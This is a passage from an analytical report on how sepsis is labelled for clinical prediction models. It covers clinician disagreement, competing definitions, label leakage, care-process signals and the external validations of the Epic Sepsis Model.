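Agreement is higher, though still limited, on real patients. *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit* (Lopansri, Miller and colleagues, 2019) covered 249 patients at seven US hospitals, all with at least two SIRS signs. Doctors decided whether an infection was the cause. The attending physician gave an opinion within a day of admission. Two investigators at the hospital judged the case again from the records at discharge, with a third to break ties, and a panel of three outside experts did so later. They could choose sepsis, SIRS without infection, or indeterminate.

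The attending physician and the outside panel agreed on 179 of the 249 patients, or 72%. Lopansri and colleagues calculated kappa in two ways. The common version, which estimates chance agreement from how often each side used each category, was 0.53. Free-marginal kappa treats the three categories as equally likely by chance, so chance agreement is 33% and kappa is (0.72 − 0.33) / 0.67, or 0.58. The investigators' verdicts at discharge agreed better with the panel's, with a common kappa of 0.76, but the panel had seen those verdicts, so this figure is an upper bound.

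The average free-marginal kappa between early and late diagnoses was only 0.24 for infections of the lungs and airways, compared with 0.70 for infections elsewhere. This is a large exception, because pneumonia was the most common infection in the study.

What happened to patients without sepsis matters most for training labels. In 106 cases the discharge verdict and all three panel members agreed that the patient did not have it, yet 60 of those patients, or 57%, received antibiotics in intensive care. Lopansri and colleagues tried to work out why doctors had treated some such patients and not others. They used vital signs, blood results, demographic details and even the words in physicians' comments, but no combination predicted treatment with an AUROC above about 0.7. A label that relies on antibiotics therefore includes decisions that the records only partly explain, about patients whom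 experts later judged not to be infected. (The data came from a trial of a commercial sepsis test, and the company behind it, which had staff among the authors, benefits if diagnosis looks difficult. The antibiotic figures are hard to explain away on those grounds.)

Agreement figures depend heavily on the share of patients who are easy to classify. *Discordant identification of pediatric severe sepsis by research and clinical definitions* compared physicians' diagnoses with formal criteria for 6,925 children in intensive care. The two methods agreed on 94% of the children, mostly because neither identified severe sepsis. At least one method identified it in 706 children, and both did in only 301 of those, or 43%. Kappa was 0.57. The 43% figure varied by region, from 31% in North America to 85% in South America.

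A study from Hong Kong is more encouraging. In *A surveillance method to identify patients with sepsis from electronic health records*, clinicians reviewing the same charts reached a weighted kappa of 0.75, a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, and settled their disagreements by discussion. A computed rule then matched their verdicts with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom it left unflagged) of 86%. This suggests the diagnosis is not entirely subjective, but these reviewers were separating sepsis from uncomplicated infection, so they probably avoided many arguments about whether a patient had an infection at all. The rule's most common error, in 15 of the 53 patients it misclassified, was to flag sepsis in someone who had no infection.

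### When treatment should start

A prediction model also needs an hour of onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) wrote up eight real cases of sepsis and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

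A model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 onset four hours ahead would prompt treatment three hours after these clinicians would have started it. An evaluator would still credit the model with a four-hour lead.

How serious this is depends on how onset is dated. If onset is when organ damage meets the last criterion for sepsis, treating seven hours earlier is good practice, since antibiotics are meant to prevent that damage. If onset is the first culture or antibiotic, the respondents were seven hours ahead of the clinicians who treated the real patients, which would suggest either that those clinicians were slow or that cases are easier to recognise on paper.

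All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey cannot show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated equally early. The antibiotic figures from Lopansri and colleagues suggest quite a few. The seven hours measure how far the label lags behind clinicians' willingness to treat, which is different from their ability to tell who is septic.

Weissman and colleagues recommend that developers predict outcomes that match bedside decisions. This would fix the delay but make the label depend even more on clinicians' judgement, so the approach is better suited to a tool for deciding when to treat than to one for finding patients doctors have overlooked.

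### Bedside judgement against computed rules

Physicians surveyed about written cases cannot examine the patient. At a 22-bed surgical intensive-care unit in Mannheim, Germany, senior physicians filled in a questionnaire at 2 p.m. each day, recording whether they thought each patient had sepsis. Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022), in *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, collected 7,291 questionnaires over a year. The researchers gave no instructions on how to diagnose sepsis because they wanted the physicians' everyday clinical judgment. They then used the same patients' records to compute one label under the older SIRS-based definition and another under Sepsis-3.

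The two computed labels were nearly identical. They were positive for sepsis in 32.9% and 33.6% of stays, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.957 (a chance-corrected measure read like kappa). But the physicians had diagnosed sepsis in 42.6% of stays, and each rule matched only about two-thirds of those diagnoses.

The rules agree so well because they use the same test for suspected infection, and nearly everyone in intensive care meets the next condition. Even on days when physicians recorded no sepsis, 89.5% of the questionnaires corresponded to a SOFA score of 2 or more. Whether a patient meets a rule therefore depends mainly on the culture and antibiotic orders, and it makes little difference whether the rule then checks for inflammation or organ damage. In 16.6% of the stays in which physicians had diagnosed sepsis, those orders did not meet the test for suspected infection.

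Agreement on timing was worse. Lindner and colleagues counted a match if the rule put the onset within the 24 hours before the physician's first sepsis diagnosis. The rules had sensitivities of 53% to 57%, but only 29% to 38% for patients who developed sepsis after entering the unit, the group an early warning is meant to help. Most of the failures were late or missing detections, so the label again lagged behind the physicians' diagnoses. Part of the mismatch comes from the method, though. A rule that identified a patient 30 hours before the physician did was counted as wrong, although it might have been right, and a daily questionnaire can only roughly time a diagnosis.

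Physicians also sometimes did not diagnose sepsis when both parts of the label were present. On 157 questionnaires the physician recorded a suspected infection without sepsis, and 153 of these patients had a SOFA score of 2 or more. Presumably the physicians attributed the organ damage to something else, such as a brain haemorrhage, since almost half the unit's patients came from neurosurgery. The formula S × D does not account for whether the infection caused the damage.

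In a separate test on 126 patients, the physicians' alpha for sepsis against no sepsis was 0.94, which is close agreement. But only three raters took part, all from one unit, and they handed patients over to each other. Most of the physicians interviewed about the survey told Lindner and colleagues that it had led them to discuss diagnoses more regularly. People who work together can share a mistaken habit of diagnosis, so their agreement is not enough to make their diagnoses the true standard.

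The same raters agreed only slightly on whether they suspected an infection. Lindner and colleagues conclude that suspicion of infection is an unclear clinical concept, which would be a problem for every label based on it. The wording of the question may partly explain the low agreement. Physicians answered "yes" on only 5.7% of the questionnaires about patients in septic shock, most likely because they already considered the infection known rather than suspected.

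Agreement is evidence of reproducibility, meaning that another doctor, or the same rule run again, would give the same answer. It does not establish validity, which is whether the answer is correct. The two computed labels in Mannheim agreed almost perfectly with each other, but both missed about three in ten of the septic patients the physicians identified. Disagreement is more informative because it sets a minimum on error. If each of the five cases in the survey by Rhee and colleagues has one right answer about whether the patient had severe sepsis, at least a third of the answers were wrong, even if the majority was right every time. Disagreement does not set a maximum, since all 94 physicians could have been wrong about the same case.

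The physicians in Mannheim were not independent of the label either, because it relies on cultures and antibiotics from care they supervised. The comparison shows that the computed label differs from the opinion of the doctors whose orders it uses, but it cannot show which is closer to the patient's true condition.

### The same patients under different rules

Developers using Sepsis-3 can define onset in at least three ways: as the rise in SOFA, the suspicion of infection, or whichever comes first. In a Boston hospital's public database of intensive-care stays, the number of usable sepsis cases ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on the onset definition and the time window around it. These choices also changed the AUROC of a given type of model by up to 6 points, while the best type of model had an advantage of only 1 to 5 points when the definition was fixed. The weakest type scored higher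 against suspicion of infection than the strongest type did against the earlier of the two events, so a reader comparing those two results from separate papers would have picked the weaker model.

The main reason for the gap was that the readings were tested on different patients. The analysis excluded anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care. Using the earliest onset time excluded more people, and those who remained were harder to predict. Much of the gap closed when all the readings used the same patients. The width of the window in which SOFA had to rise had little effect on prediction performance, but it changed the number of cases considerably.

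Developers also adapt the rule to the data they have. Two papers from 2026 did so, a decade after Sepsis-3 was meant to bring some uniformity. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* had no microbiology records, so it altered the Sepsis-3 definition and acknowledged that this might make the label less specific. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a hospital's specialist sepsis team reviewed flagged patients within hours, using a modified version of the older criteria, and time zero was when the team confirmed the case.

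Dutta and colleagues made the largest comparison across whole definitions. They ran the second version of the ESM at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals from March to August 2024 and hid its scores from staff so that alerts could not influence care. The model had been trained on about 250,000 earlier encounters from the same hospital system, with Sepsis-3 as the label. They evaluated its scores on 198,494 new encounters against three definitions of sepsis.

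| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters labelled as sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to time zero | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
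| Median lead time at that threshold | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

Even if every SEP-1 case also met Sepsis-3, at least 3,466 of the Sepsis-3 cases (59%) would not have met SEP-1. Some of the differences between definitions follow from their wording. Among people who went home from the emergency department, 374 had sepsis under Sepsis-3 and six under the ASE, as expected given that the ASE requires four days of antimicrobial treatment.

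The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1, although its developers trained it on Sepsis-3. A likely reason is that a later time zero gives the model more data, and the three AUROCs rank in the same order as the median times to time zero. Another possible reason is that SEP-1 relies heavily on vital signs and blood results, which the model uses as direct inputs. Dutta and colleagues tested neither explanation, and the patients also differ between definitions.

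The order changes under the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would score the incidence of the label. Dutta and colleagues describe performance as highest for Sepsis-3 on this measure, but Sepsis-3 cases are also the most common, which raises the score. The model scored about 8 times as high as random guessing on Sepsis-3, 13 times as high on SEP-1 and 6 times as high on the ASE.

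Easy patients also raise the AUROCs for all encounters, much as they raised the 94% agreement on children. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and almost none of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the model's AUROC on Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. A hospital could truthfully report an AUROC anywhere from 0.69 to 0.94 for the same set of scores, depending on the definition of sepsis and which patients it counted.

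### Whether severe cases are clear

One could argue that all this disagreement concerns borderline patients, and that doctors and rules identify the seriously ill, for whom treatment matters most. Case E supports this, since 93 of the 94 physicians called it severe sepsis or septic shock.

But the patient in case A was also in shock and respiratory failure, and the physicians split almost evenly. Case E was clear because a laboratory had found bacteria in the blood, not simply because the patient was sicker. A doctor can see that a patient is severely ill without knowing whether infection is the cause, and in intensive care there are many other possible causes.

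In the Mannheim data, too, the severity of a patient's condition was no guide to whether the patient had sepsis. When Lindner and colleagues restricted the comparison to severe sepsis and septic shock, agreement on onset remained only fair. Patients whose worst diagnosis was SIRS without infection died in 19.5% of stays, compared with 5.9% for those whose worst diagnosis was sepsis or severe sepsis and 39.7% for those with septic shock. The high figure for SIRS came mainly from neurosurgical patients.

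The ESM was also least accurate at ranking the sickest patients. Dutta and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.74 for Sepsis-3, 0.73 for SEP-1 and 0.65 for the ASE among patients whom triage nurses judged to need immediate attention. When most patients have abnormal readings, those readings are less useful for distinguishing patients who have sepsis from those who don't.

The disputed group is also not small. Lopansri and colleagues obtained no unanimous verdict on 74 of their 249 patients (30%), even after discharge. The reply works well enough for a health department counting deaths from septic shock with bacteria in the blood, because disagreement about mild cases will have little effect on the count. It works less well for an early-warning model, which has to be useful before the laboratory result arrives, when a patient like the one in case E may look much like the one in case A.

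### Recovering the labelling rule from the data

Comparing labels shows that they differ, but not which component determines them. In *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) devised a way to identify that component from the data alone. They used measurements from 620 patients in the Mannheim surgical unit, so their result is not independent of the one by Lindner and colleagues. The two papers also share authors.

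Their tool is a generalised additive model, which predicts the label by adding up one curve for each input. The curve for temperature, for example, shows how much each temperature raises or lowers the prediction. A flat curve at zero means that the input contributes nothing. The method has two steps:

1. Fit models with different combinations of candidate inputs, and find the simplest one that reproduces the label almost perfectly.
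2. Put the other inputs back in. If their curves go flat, the inputs from the first step define the label, and the others had only been correlated with it.

The first test used the liver part of the SOFA score, where the answer was known because the score depends only on bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. A model given only bilirubin scored 100% on a measure of fit that runs from 0% for always predicting the average to 100% for an exact match. A model given four other blood measurements but no bilirubin scored 26%. When bilirubin was added, the curves showing the effect of the other four went flat. The bilirubin curve had steps at the thresholds in the official scoring table.

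For the Sepsis-3 label, Hagmann and colleagues gave the method six candidate variables: suspected infection, the highest SOFA score in the past 24 hours, white cell count, cardiac output, sodium, and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Suspected infection alone reached a fit of 98%, compared with 6% for the other five together. When they combined all six, the curves for the other five, including SOFA, went flat.

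That surprised them, since SOFA is half of the definition. It happened because only 522 of the 28,122 observations with a suspected or verified infection had a SOFA score below 2. The probability of a positive label given suspicion was therefore 27,600 / 28,122, or 0.98. In the formula Y = S × D, D was almost always 1 whenever S was 1, so Y ≈ S. In practice, the sepsis label in this unit recorded whether the patient met the rule for suspected infection.

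The figure should be lower where patients are less ill. In the hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, it is 0.71, because 50 of the 70 patients whom clinicians suspected had a positive label. On an ordinary ward, the label would depend more on organ damage, and a method like this one might well identify SOFA as a second defining input. However, much of the research on sepsis prediction uses intensive-care records, and the Mannheim result is a serious warning for that research.

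Hagmann and colleagues distinguish inputs that define a label from leakage, since a doctor may legitimately use bilirubin to judge the liver, and so may a model. They are concerned about circularity, which they demonstrated with a neural network for the liver score. The network was 97% accurate with bilirubin among its 43 inputs. When they withheld bilirubin at test time, it predicted a score of zero in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76%, about the same as always predicting zero. It had not learned to use the other 42 inputs as a fallback.

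They infer that sepsis models will fail in the same way when the defining inputs are missing, but this inference goes somewhat beyond the experiment. Few developers give a model the finished variable "suspected infection". They are more likely to include the orders from which the rule derives it, or traces of those orders. The experiment also took labels and inputs from the same moment, whereas a warning system has to predict a label hours ahead. Hagmann and colleagues expect the problem to carry over because a patient's readings at noon tend to resemble those at six in the evening, but they did not test this.

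## Input experiments: what a model can predict from the record of care alone

The bilirubin experiment showed that a network depended on one input. Other researchers have tested whole groups of inputs by removing them or by giving a model only those inputs. For sepsis, the most important group is the care-process signals, such as which tests staff ordered and at what hour. If these signals alone predict outcomes well, readers cannot tell from a high AUROC whether a model relies on the patient's condition or on the staff's reaction to it.

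### The hour of a test against its result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in a single year. They examined how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival.

Ignoring the test results at first, they adjusted for age, sex and race and found that having had the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these and more likely to survive for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

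Next, they compared the timing of a test with its result. For each patient they picked one test of each type at random, along with the previous test of that type, and fitted generalised additive models. One model used the results and whether the laboratory had flagged them as high or low. The other used the hour, the day of the week and the time between the two tests. They could do this for 210 types of test. For 36 of them, neither model predicted survival better than age, sex and race did. For 118 of the remaining 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did.

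The time of a white cell count can predict survival better than its result. Among patients tested at 4 a.m. with a normal count, 85.4% were alive three years later. Among those tested at 4 p.m., survival was 93.0% with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is ill, so the order itself is a bad sign. Timing also predicted survival better than the result did for three tests used in SOFA (creatinine, bilirubin and platelets), but for lactate the result was the better predictor.

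Agniel and colleagues regard this as useful information rather than noise to be removed. In their view, a 4 a.m. order reflects a doctor's experience and intuition, which the record often contains nowhere else. Clinicians' worry does predict which patients will do badly, and a circular label cannot explain the signal, because the outcome was death, which does not depend on anyone ordering a culture.

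The comparison was deliberately crude. Each model used a single type of test, whereas a sepsis model combines dozens of measurements. Much of the advantage of timing also came from the interval between tests. When the researchers used only one test per patient, the test result was the best single predictor for 106 of the 248 test types, and the hour of the test was the best for 104. The patients also included people visiting clinics, so the hour partly indicated whether someone was in hospital at all. That would be less useful to a model whose patients are all in hospital already.

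### Predicting from the bill

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how much a model could predict from a day's record of care without any measurements. They used billing records from 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals. A bill might list two blood cultures, a lactate test and an antibiotic, but it contains no test results, vital signs or notes.

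Researchers trained a neural network on charges from the first calendar day, demographic details, and basic facts about the admission. They compared its AUROCs with published figures for models that used the full records of two hospitals.

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

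Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with scores in this range may be deriving their predictions from clinicians' own decisions. They propose the charges-only scores as a benchmark that a model should beat before anyone claims that it can guide decisions about individual patients. They also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor who orders a test to check for a dangerous condition and gets a result that rules it out. The model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered, and the doctor may then investigate further to find out why.

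A second experiment supports their interpretation. A network trained only on heart-attack patients predicted the outcomes of later heart-attack patients better than one trained on all patients, despite having far less data. They argue that this is because the same order means different things in different illnesses, so a model that learns from orders does better once a clinician has made the diagnosis.

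Whether the scores in the table are close is debatable. The charges model, with an AUROC of 0.89, ranked 11% of pairs wrongly, while the full-record model, with an AUROC of 0.95, ranked 5% wrongly, less than half the rate. But the two models used different patients, and several differences put the charges model at a disadvantage. For example, the full-record models had 24 hours of data, while the charges model had only 30 minutes for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m.

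The charges model also had information beyond clinicians' suspicion. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report that demographic and admission details alone captured most of the predictive signal, and a patient's age is not a clinical judgement. Some charges also reflect the patient's condition quite directly. A charge for a ventilator, for example, usually means that the patient could not breathe well enough without it.

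None of the three outcomes was sepsis. The first day's charges would be an even more questionable input for predicting a sepsis label, because they could include the culture and antibiotics that help define the label.

### Inputs that depend on later events

The discharge codes that Ramadan and colleagues tested predicted death in hospital better than either model in the table, but unlike care-process signals, they would not be available when a model has to make its prediction. In one of the team's models, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the predicted odds of death by about 220.

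Ramadan and colleagues found such codes among the inputs in 40% of the same-stay prediction papers they examined. Their search favoured papers with many citations per year, so the mistake also appears in widely cited work. The 40% figure does not measure how much the mistake inflated each paper's results. Some codes describe conditions doctors would have known about on the first day, such as a broken leg or long-standing diabetes. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies of private hospital data are at least as badly affected, but acknowledge having no evidence for this.

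One of their models also relied heavily on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which is very unlikely to affect whether a patient survives. They suggest that when clinicians take the time to record something so minor, the patient is probably stable. If so, even a leaked input can carry information about the care process.

A leak can be much harder to see. In *A case study on deep learning label leakage*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe a model that their team at Duke University's hospitals built to predict sepsis in children six hours ahead. Its AUROC was 0.936 on test data and 0.937 on 6,545 later hospital encounters. The team then ran it on live data for two months without showing the results to bedside staff. They expected about two alarms a day and got about 30. Almost every child in the emergency department set one off within an hour of arriving.

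Tang and colleagues traced the fault to the way they had prepared the data:

1. They had cut each septic child's record at the moment the child met the definition of sepsis. This reduced the average length of those records from 459.6 hours to 39.6. The other children's records, which they had not cut in this way, averaged 77.3 hours.
2. The network needed records of equal length, so they set the length at 168 hours and filled any empty hours with zeros. A septic record of 40 hours would get 128 hours of zeros, and a non-septic record of 77 hours would get 91.
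3. The network used layer normalisation, a common step that rescales its internal values using their mean and spread. Records with more zeros ended up with a smaller mean.
4. The network learned to associate the smaller mean, and therefore a short record, with sepsis.
5. In live use, every child who had just arrived had a short record, so the model raised an alarm.

The length of a septic child's record depended on when sepsis would begin, which nobody could know in advance. Checking the inputs one by one would not have revealed this leak, because each reading could have had a correct timestamp. Testing on later patients did not reveal it either, because the team had given the model each child's data all at once, whereas in live use the data arrived gradually.

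When the team retrained the network without layer normalisation, its AUROC fell to 0.782, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.440 to 0.01. These figures show only roughly how much of the original performance was real. Removing the normalisation may have made the network harder to train, which would exaggerate the effect of the leak. But if the septic records were still cut short, the network could have found another way to use their length, which would understate the effect.

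### A test in intensive care that found little effect

In 2026, researchers tested the hypothesis that sepsis models mainly learn care intensity, meaning how much clinicians order for patients they already suspect have sepsis. They registered four tests and the thresholds for passing them before they had access to any data. The main analysis covered 65,241 adult intensive-care stays at the Boston hospital whose discharge codes Ramadan and colleagues had used.

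None of the four tests confirmed the hypothesis. The model predicted the Sepsis-3 label with an AUROC of about 0.90, and removing the care-intensity inputs lowered this by only 0.003. A simple model that used only those inputs reached 0.66, below the registered threshold of 0.70. A more flexible model reached 0.73, but it was a secondary check. At this hospital, a model could predict the label in intensive care without data on how intensively staff were treating the patient.

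The same removal lowered AUROC by 0.076 in a database of 136,864 intensive-care stays from 208 US hospitals. The researchers suggest that care intensity may matter more at community hospitals than at an elite academic centre. Their explanation is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and pooling data from many hospitals can produce a similar effect for another reason.

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients. One measures everybody's lactate and has a sepsis rate of 20%, while the other measures nobody's and has a rate of 5%. Within each hospital, the lactate order can't distinguish patients who have sepsis from those who don't. Across both hospitals, it has an AUROC of 0.67 because it indicates which hospital a patient is in. Some of the 0.076 could have come from differences between hospitals like these. Measuring how much came from clinicians' concern about particular patients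 would require repeating the comparison within each hospital.

The researchers conclude that models at the academic centre detect genuine biological signal. Their result is evidence that the models use patient measurements, but it concerns only the inputs. The Sepsis-3 label still depends on clinicians' suspicion of infection.

### When orders and results predict equally well

Care-process signals look much more powerful when the patients are not all in intensive care. An analysis of 305,732 admissions to the same Boston hospital, about a fifth of which included intensive care, compared models that used test-ordering patterns with models that used laboratory results and vital signs. These are the AUROCs on 45,805 admissions that the models had not seen in training:

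| Outcome | Ordering patterns | Results and vital signs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.926 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.888 |
| Death in hospital | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.934 |

Ordering patterns alone predicted sepsis almost as well as all the inputs combined. One likely reason for the contrast with the pre-registered test is that intensive-care staff monitor nearly all their patients closely, so the amount of monitoring reveals less about differences between them. On ordinary wards, the amount of monitoring varies far more with how worried the staff are.

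The sepsis models' inputs included flags for antimicrobial drugs, as did those of the first version of the ESM. Removing the flags lowered the AUROC of the ordering model from 0.913 to 0.897 and that of the model based on results and vital signs from 0.923 to 0.915. Even this second, supposedly physiological model had therefore been using a treatment decision.

Ablation, which means removing a group of inputs to see how much performance drops, can be misleading, as the sepsis figures in the table show. Removing the ordering patterns from the combined model lowers the AUROC by 0.002, which is even less than the drop in the pre-registered test. Removing the results and vital signs instead lowers it by 0.014. The combined model's AUROC is 0.426 above chance, so the two drops together account for less than 4% of that margin. Either group of inputs can supply most of the rest without the other.

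A small drop therefore cannot show that a group of inputs is uninformative. In the pre-registered test, the better evidence against the care-intensity hypothesis is that those inputs performed weakly by themselves, at 0.66 to 0.73.

The result also depends on whether the researchers retrain the model after removing the inputs. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks tend to rely on simple features and sometimes fail to use complex ones that predict better. Suppose a network relies entirely on lactate orders although the vital signs contain the same information. If its developers delete the orders and retrain it, it will learn to use the vital signs and its AUROC will barely change. If they instead withhold the orders from the finished network, as Hagmann and colleagues did with bilirubin, its performance may fall sharply. That drop would show that the network depends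 on the orders, but the developers would have to retrain it to find out whether other inputs can replace them.

### Why removing orders does not remove judgement

After a developer deletes every order, the data still contain the extra vital signs that worried staff take. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more frequently were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. A model can detect this more frequent recording without the times of the readings.

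Suppose a model's only input is each patient's highest pulse over the past four hours. In that time, staff check one patient once and another, who worries them, eight times. If both patients are equally well and each reading has an independent 10% chance of exceeding 110 through ordinary fluctuation, the highest reading has a 10% chance of exceeding 110 for the first patient and a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) for the second. The difference comes from the extra checks, so this physiological measurement also reflects how worried staff were.

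Laboratory results have the same problem. When nobody ordered a test, developers often fill the gap with a normal value, so any other value reveals that a test took place. In one set of hospital records, 49% of emergency-department patients with sepsis had no recorded organ failure until after clinicians suspected infection. These patients were missing an average of 4.2 of the five laboratory measurements used to identify organ failure, compared with 2.8 for the other patients with sepsis. Some of the 49% may already have had organ failure that earlier tests would have detected.

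Yang and colleagues warn that neither a single ablation nor a ranking of the most important inputs can establish the causal contribution of clinicians' judgement. That judgement is itself a response to the patient. Suppose doctors order a lactate test when a patient has a fever or looks grey, and the record contains temperature but not skin colour. If a developer deletes the lactate order and retrains the model, the model can still use temperature to recover the part of the doctors' judgement that came from the fever. The drop in AUROC therefore measures only the loss of the part that came from skin colour, although the doctors' judgement included both.

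A larger drop would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from something the doctor noticed at the bedside, a protocol that requires the test for certain patients, or differences between hospitals. Even the hour of a test can carry information about biology as well as care. Agniel and colleagues point out that some laboratory values rise and fall over the day for biological reasons.

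To isolate the effect of clinicians' judgement, researchers would have to vary the care while keeping the patients comparable. A hospital could measure a randomly chosen group of patients on a fixed schedule, with extra tests allowed for safety but hidden from the model. The number of readings would no longer reflect anyone's concern, so comparing the model's performance on this group and on patients under usual care would show how much that concern had helped it. With existing records, developers can at least follow Yang and colleagues' advice to establish whether each important input came from routine monitoring, a protocol or a clinician's suspicion. The record may show the same number for a pulse taken at the start of every shift and one taken because a nurse was worried, but the second reading would not exist for a patient nobody was worried about.

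## Validation studies: the Epic Sepsis Model before and after clinicians act

The ESM is a commercial product, and its first version had fixed weights, so outside researchers could not remove an input and retrain it. But they could choose which of its scores to include when evaluating it. If the model ranks patients well only after clinicians have acted, it gives little early warning.

### How Epic built version 1

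Epic developed version 1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score. A penalty during training keeps the weights small.

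Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated each onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh says the model in effect learned to predict the cases clinicians had noticed, at the time they noticed them, even though clinicians miss some cases.

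Dating onset from an intervention can keep everything that follows clinicians' recognition of sepsis out of the training data, but only if that intervention is the first sign of their concern. If onset for the patient with the fever were set at 11:00, when the antibiotics started, the lactate order from 09:00 and the culture order from 10:00 would remain available as advance information. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so in daily use a dose given for a suspected infection could raise the score of a patient whom staff were already treating.

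Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### The 2021 validation and Epic's reply

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They counted a stay as septic if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis together with two SIRS signs and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

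The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the stays with sepsis (67%). About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. If staff had reassessed patients every time the score exceeded 6, they would have needed to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

Singh thought the two sides' results differed because they disagreed about what sepsis is and when it begins, not because Epic had miscalculated. Dutta and colleagues note a later result that supports him, in which another group defined sepsis by diagnostic codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1. The model's measured performance can therefore match its developer's figure or fall far short of it, depending on how sepsis is labeled.

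The 2021 study also recorded whether patients received antibiotics in time, meaning before onset or within three hours after it. Of the 1,709 septic patients the model missed, 60% did. Of those it flagged, 183 did not. These published figures imply the following split:

| Septic patients | Flagged | Missed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in time | 660 | about 1,025 | 39% |
| Antibiotics late or never | 183 | about 684 | 21% |

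The model was about half as likely to flag patients whom clinicians treated late as those they treated promptly, so it did worst on the patients who most needed a warning. We would expect this difference if the score rose partly because of the treatment. But we would also expect it if the same patients' sepsis was hard for both clinicians and the model to detect, and the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

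Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported Epic's objection that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic said their low threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, and a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

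A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than 67% of septic patients. The AUROC of 0.63 would not have changed, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

The 183 patients are a better argument because they are the ones whose care an alert could have changed. To reach them, staff would have needed to respond to 6,971 flagged patients, or 38 for each of the 183. Some of the 183 may have had cultures or a lactate test before the alert, since a doctor can suspect sepsis and still be slow to give antibiotics.

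### Scoring the model before the first order

Three years later, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 more strictly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They scored the model only on predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. That order served as a recognition proxy, a recorded event that stands for the moment clinicians recognised the problem. This report calls the method pre-recognition evaluation.

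Their data covered 77,582 stays at the same Michigan centre from October 2018 to December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%), under a label that combined the CDC's surveillance definition with SEP-1. In 84.8% of the septic stays, clinicians had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. The lactate test came first in 47.1% of cases, antibiotics in 23.7% and blood cultures in 20.0%. Clinicians usually placed these three orders only shortly before the patient met the criteria, with median intervals of 43 to 55 minutes.

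Kamran and colleagues gave each stay its highest score within the period they were examining, and used Michigan's own alert threshold of 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The top row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it doesn't measure early warning. The middle row nearly matches the 2021 result. In the bottom row, 5% of the flagged stays were septic, the same share as among all stays, so flagging was no better than picking patients at random.

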